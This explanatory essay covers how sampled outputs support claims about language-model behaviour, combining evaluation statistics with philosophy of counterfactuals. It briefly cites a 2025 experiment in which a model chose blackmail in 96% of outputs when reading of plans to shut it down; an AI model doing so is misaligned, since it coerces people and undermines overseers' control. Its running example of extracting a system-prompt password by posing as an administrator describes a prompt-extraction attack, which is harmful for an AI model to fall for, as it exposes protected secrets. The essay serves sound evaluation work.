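# What sampled outputs show about how a language model would or might behave

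## What an evaluation samples and what a report claims

An evaluation of a large language model tests the model by giving it prepared inputs, collecting the text or actions it produces, and counting how often a certain behaviour appears. Developers, government institutes and outside laboratories run these tests before and after a model's release, and their reports often state the result as a conditional, such as "under these conditions, the model would do X." For example, a company might put a password in its chat assistant's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), add that no user may learn it, and hire a tester to try to extract it. The tester might then report, "If a user claimed to be an administrator, the assistant would disclose the password."

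A reader of that sentence cannot tell how many conversations it rests on or how many of them ended in disclosure. The tester may have tried fifty messages and reported only the one that worked. The reader also cannot tell which version of the assistant was running, how the software picked its words, or who decided that a reply counted as disclosure. These details matter because the replies are random, so the same message can bring a refusal the first time and the password the second. The tester has seen only a sample of replies, and the claim is about the distribution they came from.

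### The chance behind a single output

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) adopts the standard definition of a language model as a system that computes a probability distribution over possible next words. In practice, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the output is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of all the picks gives the probability of the whole output. The model and the picking rule together therefore determine the probability of every possible reply.

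Engineers call the rules for picking each token decoding settings. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their combined probability to reach a chosen total, such as 95%. Greedy decoding, or temperature zero, always takes the most probable token.

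Suppose the assistant has three candidates for its first token after the administrator's message, and it gives the password if and only if its reply begins with "The".

| Decoding setting | "Sorry" | "I" | "The" (password follows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
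| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Every row uses the same model and message, but the disclosure rate ranges from zero to almost one in five. A tester who used greedy decoding would correctly find the password safe under that setting, but few users encounter a model that decodes greedily. Michaelov and colleagues note that greedy decoding is rare today even with models whose weights anyone can download, and that companies selling closed products generally do not state their decoding strategy. Such products may also add hidden system prompts and output filters.

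*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) argues that lowering the temperature to get steadier results is a mistake unless the lower temperature is itself under study, because it can change the expected score. In the paper's true/false example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from one third to one, so its expected score at temperature 1 is two thirds. At temperature zero, the model always correctly answers the questions where that chance was above one half and always misses those where it was below, which raises the expected score to three quarters.

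Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI safety institutes. The guidance recommends that evaluators record the temperature, top-p and top-k values, the model version, the provider, and whether safeguards were on or off. These belong to a test's stated conditions, which are everything reported as held fixed, including the system prompt, the input, the tools and the number of attempts. The version can affect scores substantially. Michaelov and colleagues cite a benchmark on identifying prime numbers, on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.

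Once the conditions are fixed, each input x has a definite probability p(x) that one sampled output will show the behaviour in question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the input's elicitation probability. In the table's first row, p(x) is 10%. The tester never sees p(x) directly, since any single reply either contains the password or does not, but can estimate it by sending the same message many times and taking the fraction of replies that disclose the password.

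Most reports cover more than one message, so they need an average. Let D be a distribution of inputs, a rule that makes some inputs more likely than others. The rate over D is the mean of p(x) when x is drawn from D. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) treats a special case in which the model decodes greedily and the behaviour is a single token. Each p(x) is then exactly zero or one, so only the draw of the input is random. With ordinary sampling, the draw of the output is random too. A report also needs to describe D, because messages that the company's staff invent and messages from production traffic, the conversations a released product handles in real use, can give very different averages for the same assistant.

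### Four claims in one sentence

The tester's sentence about the administrator could mean that the assistant disclosed the password once. A single reply, read correctly, is enough to support that claim. It shows that p(x) was above zero under the test conditions, but not whether it was 1 in 2 or 1 in 10,000. Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed product sufficient for this kind of existence proof, but they hold that evaluating such a product also requires some assurance that the version under test does not change.

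The sentence could instead be a rate claim, which is about how often the behaviour occurs under specified conditions. Repeatedly sampling one input can support a rate claim about that input, such as "This message brings out the password in about 10% of replies." A rate claim about a class of inputs, such as "People who claim to be administrators get the password in about 10% of replies," requires a sample of inputs from that class.

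A company worried about a determined intruder may care most about something else again, namely whether the password will come out at least once in n attempts. If each attempt succeeds with chance p and the attempts are independent, all n fail with chance (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance that a single attempt discloses the password, is 1%, then ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one disclosure, a hundred give 63%, and five hundred give 99.3%. An assistant that almost never discloses the password can therefore still be almost certain to disclose it to someone once enough attempts are made. When the attempts use different inputs, the p in each factor (1 − p) is that input's own elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues call the resulting chance of at least one disclosure the aggregate risk.

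The statistical differences between these claims don't depend on whether the English "would" requires a rate close to one, or whether "might" requires anything more than a rate above zero. Those are questions about the logic of conditionals. A tester can establish the existence claim in a minute and still have no evidence about the rate over a class.

### What a count of zero leaves open

Suppose the tester sends the administrator's message 20 times and the password never appears. The observed rate is 0%, but a true rate of 5% would produce the same result more than a third of the time, since 0.95^20 is 0.36. To see which rates the result does count against, find the value of p at which zero occurrences become improbable. With the customary threshold of 5%, the equation is

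(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a behavior appears in none of 20 sampled outputs, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 13.9%. If it appears in none of 200, the bound is 1.5%. A behavior with a rate above the bound would have appeared at least once more than 95% of the time, but any lower rate remains possible. When the number of outputs, n, is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Excluding rates above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 outputs without an occurrence.

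The bound does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below 13.9%, because that claim would need a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates before the test. If every rate from zero to one was equally likely beforehand, the corresponding figure for 0 in 20 is 13.3%, so the difference matters little here. It would matter more for someone who had good reason before the test to expect a very low rate.

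The range of rates that a test cannot rule out matters because a model may be used far more often than it was tested. A behavior with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has an 82% chance of never appearing in a 200-output test, but it is almost certain to appear within 10,000 uses. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* observes that when the true rate is far below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, the sample mean is almost always zero and cannot distinguish a chance of 1 in 10 billion from one 10 billion times smaller. Repeating the test a few more times would not change this.

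When the behaviour does occur a few times, the textbook interval is the observed fraction plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, and for a fraction f of n independent outputs it is √(f(1 − f)/n). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, explain why this interval fails in small tests. At 0% or 100% the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, so 20 refusals in 20 outputs would wrongly imply that disclosure is impossible. Near 0% or 100% the interval can include impossible rates. For example, three disclosures in 20 outputs give an interval from −0.6% to 30.6%.

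The usual remedy is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. It contains every rate p for which the observed fraction lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from p instead of from the observation. Solving that condition for p gives the limits, with z = 1.96:

[f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The interval runs from 5% to 36% for 3 in 20, from zero to 16% for 0 in 20, and from zero to 1.9% for 0 in 200. The upper limits for the zero counts are slightly higher than the earlier bounds of 13.9% and 1.5% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the earlier bounds put the whole 5% at one end.

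Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated tests in which they knew the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Wilson intervals, and Bayesian intervals that start from a uniform prior, came close to their stated level throughout. Both take one line of code, so there is little reason to use the textbook interval for a small test.

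### Why repeats do not replace prompts

All of this assumes that the outputs are independent. That is approximately true when the tester resends one message and draws conclusions only about that message, but not when the tester generalizes to a class of messages.

Suppose the tester draws 100 messages at random from all those in which a user claims to be an administrator, and sends each one ten times. Half the messages bring out the password every time and the other half never do, so 500 of the 1,000 replies disclose it. The textbook formula with n = 1,000 gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. But all ten replies to a message give the same result, so the last nine add no information. The tester has only 100 independent observations, and the correct standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 points. This gives a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%, instead of 47%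 to 53%.

Miller brought the general correction, clustered standard errors, from the social sciences to language model evaluation. For every ordered pair of different outputs in the same cluster (here, replies to the same message), we multiply their deviations from the overall mean. We then divide the sum of these products by the square of the total number of outputs, add the square of the naive standard error, and take the square root to get the corrected standard error. In the example, each deviation is plus or minus 0.5, and replies to the same message always deviate in the same direction, so each product is 0.25. With 90 ordered pairs for each of 100 messages, the products sum to 2,250. Dividing by a million gives 0.00225, and adding the naive 0.00025 gives 0.0025, whose square root is 5 percentage points. If the replies to each message had been unrelated, the products would have cancelled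 on average, and the naive standard error would have needed no correction.

Miller computed clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. The clustered standard error was 1.1 times the naive one on RACE-H and just over 3 times on DROP.

If the claim concerns only those 100 messages, the sampling error in the example is zero, because ten more replies to each would again give exactly 50%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), bases its analysis on the distinction between a fixed set of questions and the wider class. In the accompanying announcement, *New Report*, NIST uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set and "generalized accuracy" for performance over the broader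 universe of similar questions. The two need different intervals, and the naive 1.6 points is correct for neither. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it allows for the choice of questions.

The same publication demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, a family of regressions that can give each question its own difficulty. An analyst can use such a model to separate the variation in results between questions from the variation among repeated answers to the same question. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports models with a separate intercept for each prompt, so that several runs of one prompt are not counted as several prompts. NIST acknowledges that generalised linear mixed models require more assumptions about the data.

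Sampling several replies to each question reduces the part of a score's error that comes from randomness in the replies, but not the part that comes from the choice of questions. Miller calculates the effect when the chance of success varies evenly from zero to one across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Repeats also distinguish situations that have the same average success rate, which one reply per message cannot do. If half the messages always work and the rest never do, an intruder who picks one at random and sends it ten times has a 50% chance of getting the password. If every message works half the time, the chance is 99.9%.

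Different prompts can be near-copies too. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how this affects scores on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants. A small mathematics model answered random sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of its average score was 2.7 points across sets drawn from 100 templates, and 9.2 points across sets with ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but the share of them that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

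A standard formula from survey research gives the loss of precision. If each source supplies m items whose results have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). In the password example, ten perfectly correlated items per source raise the standard error by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, from 1.6 to 5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, Qiu found a median correlation of only 0.034 between tasks from the same repository, but drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. An evaluator has to measure the correlation or take it from earlier results.

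Clustered standard errors are unreliable when a test has very few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on these errors contained the true value less often than their stated level when samples were small, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters achieved the stated level. Qiu tested the extreme case by drawing all 40 programming tasks from a single repository and then resampling repositories to form intervals. The intervals never contained the true score, because there was only one repository to resample. Similarly, running a single scenario many times can estimate p(x) for that scenario quite precisely, but it provides no information about how p(x) varies across scenarios.

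### Searching for failures, and judging them

The tester in the example drew messages at random, but many safety tests choose them deliberately. In red teaming, testers search for inputs or scenarios that produce unwanted behaviour. A good red team drops what fails and develops what works, so its findings are a selected sample. If a team tries 1,000 messages and reports the five that brought out the password, the success rate is 100% among the reported messages and 0.5% among all attempts. Neither figure measures how often users' messages would bring out the password, because users did not write the messages tested.

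Selection also inflates the rate for the chosen input. Suppose 200 messages each have an elicitation probability of exactly 5%, and the team sends each one ten times. The chance that at least one message elicits the behavior three or more times is 90%. If the team picks out that message and reports a rate of 30% or more, the excess over 5% is due to chance. Estimating the rate from fresh samples of the chosen message removes this error. Under guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, evaluators who tune prompts for capability tests should likewise report results on data they did not use for tuning. The guidance does not cover red teaming or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a given way, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

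A red team's finding is strong evidence for the existence claim and, if the same input is sampled afresh, for a rate on that input. It can support a rate over a class of inputs only if the search defines the class. Jones and colleagues met this condition by having one model write 100,000 attack queries, each drawn independently from a single instruction. Because the queries came from a known process and the researchers kept the failed attempts, they could calculate a meaningful rate. That rate applies to attackers who behave like the process, but not to someone who learns from each refusal and changes approach.

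Every count also depends on a grader, the person, program or model that decides whether an output shows the behaviour. Let the grader flag a share s of the true cases and, wrongly, a share w of the rest. A true rate p then appears as

ps + (1 − p)w.

If the true rate is p = 1% and the grader catches s = 90% of disclosures but wrongly flags w = 2% of other outputs, the observed rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and fewer than a third of the flagged outputs are real disclosures. Sampling more outputs narrows the interval around 2.9% but doesn't move it closer to 1%. When the count is zero, missed disclosures can make the true rate seem lower than it is. If the grader never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the disclosures, 0 flags in 200 outputs are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, twice the earlier bound.

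Simple graders are easy to apply but can easily misclassify outputs. One measure Jones and colleagues used for dangerous chemical instructions was whether a keyword appeared anywhere in the output, such as "bleach" in answers about chlorine gas. That measure would also count a warning never to mix bleach with other cleaners. When a language model does the grading, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking its verdicts against human judgements on a representative sample. If the behaviour is rare, the sample has to be large or the evaluator has to add known cases to it. At a true rate of 1%, a hundred representative outputs contain about one real case, which is too few to estimate how many the grader misses.

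## What would and might mean when outputs are random

Philosophers call "If a user claimed to be an administrator, the assistant would disclose the password" a counterfactual, a conditional about a hypothetical case. Despite the name, its antecedent, the "if" clause, may turn out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of someone who reasons that Jones would have exactly the symptoms he does have if he had swallowed arsenic, and takes this as evidence that he did.

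Suppose the assistant discloses the password in 96% of its replies. A tester can measure that rate precisely and still not know whether the sentence is true, because that depends on what "would" requires of the sentence's second half, the consequent.

### Closest worlds

Most work on the question starts from accounts that Robert Stalnaker published in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973. Both used possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. To evaluate "if A, would B", we check whether B is true in the closest worlds where A is true, meaning those that otherwise most resemble ours. Lewis required B to be true in all of them, while Stalnaker assumed that there is exactly one and required B to be true in it. When several worlds tie for closest and B is true in only some of them, the would-claim is false on Lewis's account but indeterminate on Stalnaker's, as Stefánsson notes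 in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics* (2017).

Suppose nobody sends the administrator's message today. In the closest worlds where somebody does, the assistant has the same model, system prompt and decoding settings. The program picks different tokens in different worlds, so the assistant discloses the password in some and not in others. Neither group is closer to our world, where the program picked no tokens in reply to the message. On Lewis's account, it is false that the assistant would disclose the password and also false that it would not. On Stalnaker's account, neither claim is determinately true, but it is still true that the assistant either would disclose the password or would not.

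Lewis defined "might" in terms of "would", so that "if A, might not B" is true exactly when "if A, would B" is false. This makes the two words duals, like "some" and "all". (Some swan is not white exactly when it is false that all swans are white.) If B is false in even one of the closest worlds where A is true, the might-claim is true and the would-claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this duality controversial, and much of the dispute about chancy events depends on it.

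### From a small chance to a false would-claim

Hájek argues in *Most Counterfactuals are False* that any chance of a different outcome, however small, makes a would-claim false. Take a model that shows some behaviour in 96% of its outputs, the rate at which one model chose blackmail in a 2025 experiment. The argument then has four steps:

1. If someone sent the prompt, there would be a 4% chance of an output without the behaviour.
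2. So if someone sent the prompt, the output might not show the behaviour.
3. It cannot be true both that the output would show the behaviour and that it might not.
4. So it is false that if someone sent the prompt, the output would show the behaviour.

For Hájek, the size of the chance doesn't matter. He denies that a coin would land heads even if its chance of landing tails is only one in a million. He says the same about some outcomes whose probability is one. A coin tossed forever has probability one of landing heads at some point, but it could land tails every time, so he denies that it would ever land heads. Likewise, an assistant with a 1% disclosure rate is almost certain to disclose the password at least once in a million attempts, but by Hájek's standard it is false that it would.

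The third step is the easiest to dispute. Hájek needs to assume only that the two claims cannot both be true, which is weaker than Lewis's full duality. His evidence is how people talk. "It might land tails, and it would land heads" sounds defective. A speaker who says that the coin might not land heads, and then adds "furthermore, it's not true that it would", has added nothing. People also dispute would-claims by pointing out what might happen instead.

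A natural reply to Hájek is that a high enough chance does settle what would happen. Suppose 95% is high enough, and consider 74 independent runs of the 96% model. Each run's chance of showing the behaviour is above 95%, so each would show it. It seems to follow that all 74 would show it, by a rule called agglomeration, which lets us infer "if A, would B and C" from "if A, would B" and "if A, would C". But the chance that all 74 show it is 0.96^74, or 4.9%, so there is a 95.1% chance that at least one does not. By the same standard, not all 74 would show it, which contradicts the earlier conclusion. Hájek uses the example of 100 million tosses of a coin with a 0.999999 chance of heads, and shows that a long enough sequence produces the same contradiction for any threshold short of certainty. One has to give up either the threshold or agglomeration, and he gives up the threshold.

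A computer's random numbers are not really random, because a program usually computes them from a starting number called a seed, and replaying a run with the same random noise can reproduce the output. The would-claim still fails, because the tester's sentence does not mention a seed. Hájek has a second argument that does not depend on chance, which Stefánsson illustrates with a plate. "If you had dropped the plate" leaves open how you drop it. You could drop it from one hand and catch it with the other, so the plate might not have reached the floor. The tester's antecedent likewise leaves the seed open, and for the 96% model about 4% of seeds lead to an output without the behaviour.

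Hájek accepts would-claims that have a hedge such as "probably" in the consequent. A report can therefore keep "would" strict and state the chance, as in "If someone sent this prompt, there would be a 96% chance of the behaviour." That sentence is true even by Lewis's standard, because the closest worlds in which someone sends the prompt all have the same model and settings, and so the same chance. Keeping "would" strict conflicts with everyday speech, however. Hájek has to deny that a billiard ball would roll if another one hit it, since quantum mechanics seems to leave a minute chance that it would not. He explains our confidence in such sentences by saying that they are false but fit to assert. This is much less of a problem for evaluators, because counting outputs already gives them an estimate of the chance to state.

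### When a high chance counts as would

In *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A* (2012), Leitgeb defines "would" in terms of chance. For him, "if A, would B" is true when the chance of B given A is very high, so it can be true despite rare exceptions. He also defines a weaker status, approximate truth. The conditional is approximately true to degree 1 − α when the chance of B given A is at least 1 − α, where we fix α in advance.

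With α = 0.05, the claim that the 96% model would show the behaviour is approximately true to degree 0.95. Suppose an evaluator plans 20 independent runs. For each run, the claim that it would show the behaviour meets the standard. But the chance that all 20 show it is 0.96^20, or 44%, so the claim that all of them would show it falls far short. Leitgeb accepts that joining acceptable claims with "and" can produce an unacceptable one, and compares this to error in science. When a scientist adds two quantities that are each accurate to within α, the sum may be off by 2α even though the addition is correct.

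For full truth, Leitgeb keeps "very high" vague and agglomeration valid. So if he counts all 20 claims as true, he must also count their conjunction as true, even though its chance is only 44%. Rejecting only some of the claims would be arbitrary, since the runs do not differ in any relevant way.

Leitgeb discusses the same problem for lotteries, where every ticket is very likely to lose but one must win. One of his suggestions is that "this ticket would lose" is false of each ticket, because its exact chance of losing is below one. He hopes that claims about dropped plates can still be true, because their chances may have no exact value. A language model is more like the lottery, because it has an exact chance of showing the behaviour on a given input, even if nobody has calculated it. If Leitgeb is right about lotteries, a would-claim about the 96% model is approximately true at best.

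### Facts about outputs nobody drew

Stefánsson tries to defend the plain would-claim without a threshold. He proposes that, besides the facts about what happens, there are basic facts about what would have happened, which he calls counterfacts. On this view, even if nobody sends the administrator's message today, there is a fact about which reply the assistant would have given. Inspecting the model could not reveal that fact, because the model and its settings determine only the chance of each reply.

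Hájek finds such facts wholly mysterious. He borrows a story from Stalnaker in which someone steals a fair coin before Tweedledee and Tweedledum can toss it, and they argue about whether it would have landed heads or tails. Stalnaker saw no reason to call either of them right. Hájek calls both wrong, because a fact that made the toss go one way would mean that the coin was not chancy. Stefánsson answers that if two people argued about whether they were brains in vats, one of them would be right even though no observation would settle the matter. He accepts that his counterfacts do not follow from ordinary facts, which many philosophers regard as a serious objection.

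If he is right, a test cannot establish a would-claim about a chancy output. It can only justify a credence, meaning a degree of confidence between zero and one. Stefánsson adopts a version of a thesis from Brian Skyrms, on which your credence in "if A, would B" should equal the chance of B given A that you expect:

Cr(if A, would B) = Σ Cr(Hᵢ) × Chᵢ(B given A),

where Hᵢ is the hypothesis that Chᵢ gives the true chances. A tester who thinks that the rate is either 94% or 98%, and considers the two equally likely, should have a credence of 96% in the would-claim. Observed frequencies count as evidence because they shift credence among the hypotheses. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, 96 occurrences in 100 outputs give a credence of 97/102, or about 95%.

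Stefánsson assumes that people should assert only what they know. On his model, someone knows a counterfactual only if it is true and their credence in it is justified and above a threshold, so credence alone does not entitle them to assert it. The threshold is always close to one, but it varies with context, and mentioning an unlikely failure can raise it. He uses this to explain why "it would fall to the floor, but it might not" sounds wrong even though, on his account, both halves can be true.

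Both halves can be true only if "might not" means something weaker than Lewis thought. Stalnaker and Keith DeRose take it to mean "for all I know, it is false that B would happen", which is about the speaker's knowledge. On this reading the two halves are consistent, but nobody can sensibly assert both, because they would be asserting a claim while admitting that it may be false for all they know. Stefánsson objects that some "might" claims describe physical possibilities. His objection is strong for language models, because someone who knew every token probability of the 96% model could still say that its next output might lack the behaviour, without admitting ignorance about the model. On Stefánsson's own reading, "might not" means that the ordinary facts do not settle that B would happen.

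Leitgeb also rejects duality for his version of "would". If "might" were its dual, it would be false to say that an unlikely outcome might happen, just as it is false to say this of an impossible one. He suggests reading "if A, it might be that not B" as "if A, it would be possible that not B", which is compatible with a high chance of B.

Any of these readings would let a report say consistently that a model would do something and might not do it. But Boylan argues in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism* that the burden of proof is on their defenders. "I know it's raining but it isn't raining" sounds bad because it is contradictory, and without independent evidence we should treat similar clashes as contradictions too. Boylan thinks that what Hájek's principle implies about the future provides such evidence.

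### The same argument about the future

Boylan describes a man who will leave at five and drive home by one of two routes, each of which takes 30 minutes. He has not decided which route to take, but he knows that he will be home at 5:30. He therefore also knows the weaker claim that either he will not take route A or he will be home at 5:30. Since he leaves open that he may take route A, he can conclude, and so knows, that if he takes route A, he will be home at 5:30. In the same way, someone who learns that a card is either a club or a heart can conclude that if it isn't a club, it's a heart.

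But there is a slight chance that he takes route A and gets home late. Boylan argues that if a slight chance makes "if A, would B" false, it should make "if A, will B" false too, because "if I drop the plate, it will smash, but there is a chance it won't" sounds just as bad as the version with "would". Nobody can know something false, so the man does not know the conditional and does not know that he will be home at 5:30. The same argument applies to most of what people think they know about the future.

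That includes very safe forecasts about models. Suppose a model refuses 2% of requests, independently of one another, and will handle a million requests next week from one of two data centres. The chance that it refuses none of them is 0.98^1,000,000, or about 1 in 10^8774. Its developer would ordinarily claim to know that it will refuse at least one. If Boylan's argument works, anyone who accepts Hájek's principle has to deny that the developer knows this.

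Hájek's defenders could apply the principle to "would" and exempt "will". Boylan replies that the usual reasons for accepting it apply equally to both. He adds that it sounds contradictory to say, "I don't know whether the coin will land heads if I toss it, but it's not the case that it would." His argument does not apply to someone who states only the chance of a refusal, but it is a much more serious objection to Hájek's position than a few awkward would-claims.

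Boylan argues instead that most ordinary would-claims are both chancy and true, and that we know them so long as we can ignore remote possibilities. He recommends a variant of Stalnaker's account in which one A-world is selected at random for each world, and "if A, would B" is true when B is true in the selected world. He accepts that a would-claim can then be true even though its consequent was extremely unlikely. Boylan explains our knowledge of chancy matters by the very low danger of error, as with a plate tunnelling through the floor. This helps less with the 96% model, because a failure in one output out of 25 is not remote. Few people would claim to know in advance what the next output will contain.

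### What a report can assert at 2%, 55% and 96%

Suppose the tester knows the elicitation probability for one fixed input. The table shows what the tester can then report about a single output under each account, with 95% as the threshold for approximate truth.

| Account | 2% | 55% | 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Hájek | "Might", and "a 2% chance", but not "would not" | "Might", and "a 55% chance" | "Might not", and "a 96% chance", but not "would" |
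| Leitgeb, approximate truth | "Would not" | Neither "would" nor "would not" | "Would" |
| Stefánsson | Credence of 2% in "would" | Credence of 55% in "would" | Credence of 96% in "would", assertable only if the context's threshold is lower |
| Boylan | "Would not" is probably true | "Would" is slightly more likely true than not | "Would" is probably true, but hard to claim as knowledge |

No account supports an unqualified "would" when 55% of outputs show the behaviour, even though that is a majority. At 2% and 96%, the accounts differ on whether "would" is correct, but all of them are consistent with a statement of the chance, such as "there would be a 96% chance". A report can therefore state the chance without choosing between the accounts. If it also uses an unqualified "would" for rates above some threshold, it should give the threshold and warn readers against combining such claims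 across runs.

According to Lewis and Hájek, "might" and "might not" are both true in every column, so a reader who learns only that the model might show the behaviour cannot tell whether it does so 2% or 96% of the time.

### When might rules out nothing

The problem with "might" gets worse as the rate falls. Without truncation, and at any temperature above zero, the standard formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. The model could therefore produce any text within the length limit, unless the computer rounds the probability down to zero. Any model that decodes this way might disclose the password, recite a scene from *Hamlet*, or print the private diary of someone it has no information about.

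These chances can be extremely small. If each of a text's 50 tokens has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the whole text has a probability of 1 in 10^150. A program that had produced a million outputs every second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10^24. The claim that the model might produce that text is still true, and no test could count against it.

Top-k sampling gives many of these texts zero probability. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and k is 50. Only one token in 2,000 is available at each step, so only about 1 in 10^33 of all possible ten-token texts remain possible. For the others, "would not" is true even by Hájek's standard, because the settings rule them out. This happened in the password example when top-k with k = 2 removed the token "The". Greedy decoding can also make a strict would-claim true if the system returns the same output every time.

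A behaviour usually covers many texts, though, and one wording of the password may remain possible when another does not. Changing a decoding setting can also turn a claim that a model might do something from false to true, but users would never notice the difference if the new chance is 1 in 10^150.

To be useful, a claim that a model might do something therefore needs a minimum probability or a number of attempts. A report could say that each output has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing the behaviour, or that the behaviour has a better than even chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts. A behaviour with a 2% chance per output has a better than even chance of appearing within 35 attempts, while one with a 1 in 10,000 chance needs about 6,900. Unlike a bare "might", these claims can be false, and a long enough run of outputs without the behaviour is evidence against them.

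### Antecedents that leave the details open

So far the input has been fixed, but many reports use a broader condition, such as "if deployed as an email agent". That covers countless deployments. A company could connect the model to a shop's customer inbox or to an executive's private correspondence, with different instructions and permissions in each case. Each deployment has its own chance of producing the behaviour, and the condition doesn't specify how to weight the deployments.

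Suppose there are only two kinds of deployment. The model shows the behaviour in 1% of outputs when the inbox is routine, and in 96% when it reads there that someone plans to shut it down. If 1% of deployments are of the second kind, the overall rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 96%, or about 2%. If 57% are, the rate is about 55%, and if all of them are, it is 96%. The model and its two elicitation probabilities are the same in all three cases, so there is no single chance that it would show the behaviour "if deployed as an email agent" until someone specifies how common each kind of deployment is.

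The philosophical accounts do not supply a distribution over deployments. For Hájek, the claim that a model would behave a certain way is false if the behaviour is absent from even one possible deployment. Lewis would consider the deployments closest to our world, but someone still has to decide which differences matter for closeness. Stefánsson holds that there is a fact about how his partner would have dropped the plate, and by the same reasoning there would be a fact about which inbox the company would have chosen. He concedes that some people will find this implausible. Even if such a fact exists, an evaluator cannot observe it and has to use a distribution instead.

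Making the antecedent more specific can also change the answer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a match would have lit if I had struck it, but would not have lit if I had struck it in a room without oxygen. So "if A, would B" does not entail "if A and C, would B". Lewis explains that the closest worlds where I strike the match contain oxygen, and the extra condition makes different worlds relevant. Leitgeb gets the same result from chances. The ice would probably break if you walked on it, but perhaps not if you walked on it while leaning on the arm of someone on the shore. Walkers who lean on someone are so rare that they barely affect the overall chance of the ice breaking.

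We can calculate how much a high overall rate says about a narrower condition. Suppose 96% of outputs across a distribution of deployments show the behaviour, and an extra condition C holds for a share c of those outputs. Even if every exception falls under C, the exceptions cannot make up more than 4% of all outputs, so

chance of no behaviour given C ≤ 0.04/c.

If C holds for half of the outputs, at least 92% of the outputs where C holds show the behaviour. If C holds for 4% or fewer, the rate under C could be zero.

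When a company adds a safeguard or a line to the system prompt after the test, the new condition may never have occurred in the test. In that case c is zero and the old rate sets no limit on the new one. But some extra conditions, such as the day of the week, make no difference unless they appear in the input.

The inference from "if A and C" to "if A" also fails. A red team that finds a rate of 96% in a carefully built scenario has evidence for "if A and C". A headline that leaves out the scenario's details (C) extends the result to a wider set of conditions, most of which the team may never have tested.

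### Can and would

Evaluation reports also say that a model "can" do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a traditional analysis of ability, on which people are able to do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. You are not able to teleport to Jupiter, for example, because you would fail if you tried. Philosophers have proposed many counterexamples and refinements. Harding and Sharadin adapted the analysis to software in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They hold, roughly, that a model has the capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

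A can-claim is then a would-claim with a special antecedent. Suppose a model writes a convincing threat in 98 of 100 outputs when a tester asks for one, and in 2 of 100 outputs in an office scenario where nobody asks. The first result is good evidence that the model can write threats, but little evidence of how often it would write them without being asked, which the second result measures. "Can" also differs from "might". With untruncated sampling, even a very weak model might print a correct proof of a hard theorem, but it lacks the capability because it would not do so reliably.

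A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one. If a model solves a task in none of 200 outputs, it may lack the capability, or it may have refused or misunderstood the instructions, in which case the condition "if it tried" was not met. Testers can try other prompts and tools to separate these explanations. They can also train the model further on the task, but a success may then show that the training created the capability. The condition "if it tried" is unspecific, so testers have to report which methods of getting the model to try count as meeting it.

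A claim that a model "reliably" does something again needs a rate. A model that solves a task once in 500 attempts has shown that it might solve it. Saying that it "can" solve the task may also be justified, depending on whether the user can run 500 attempts and recognise the correct answer among them.

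## Refusal tests repeated across random seeds and temperatures

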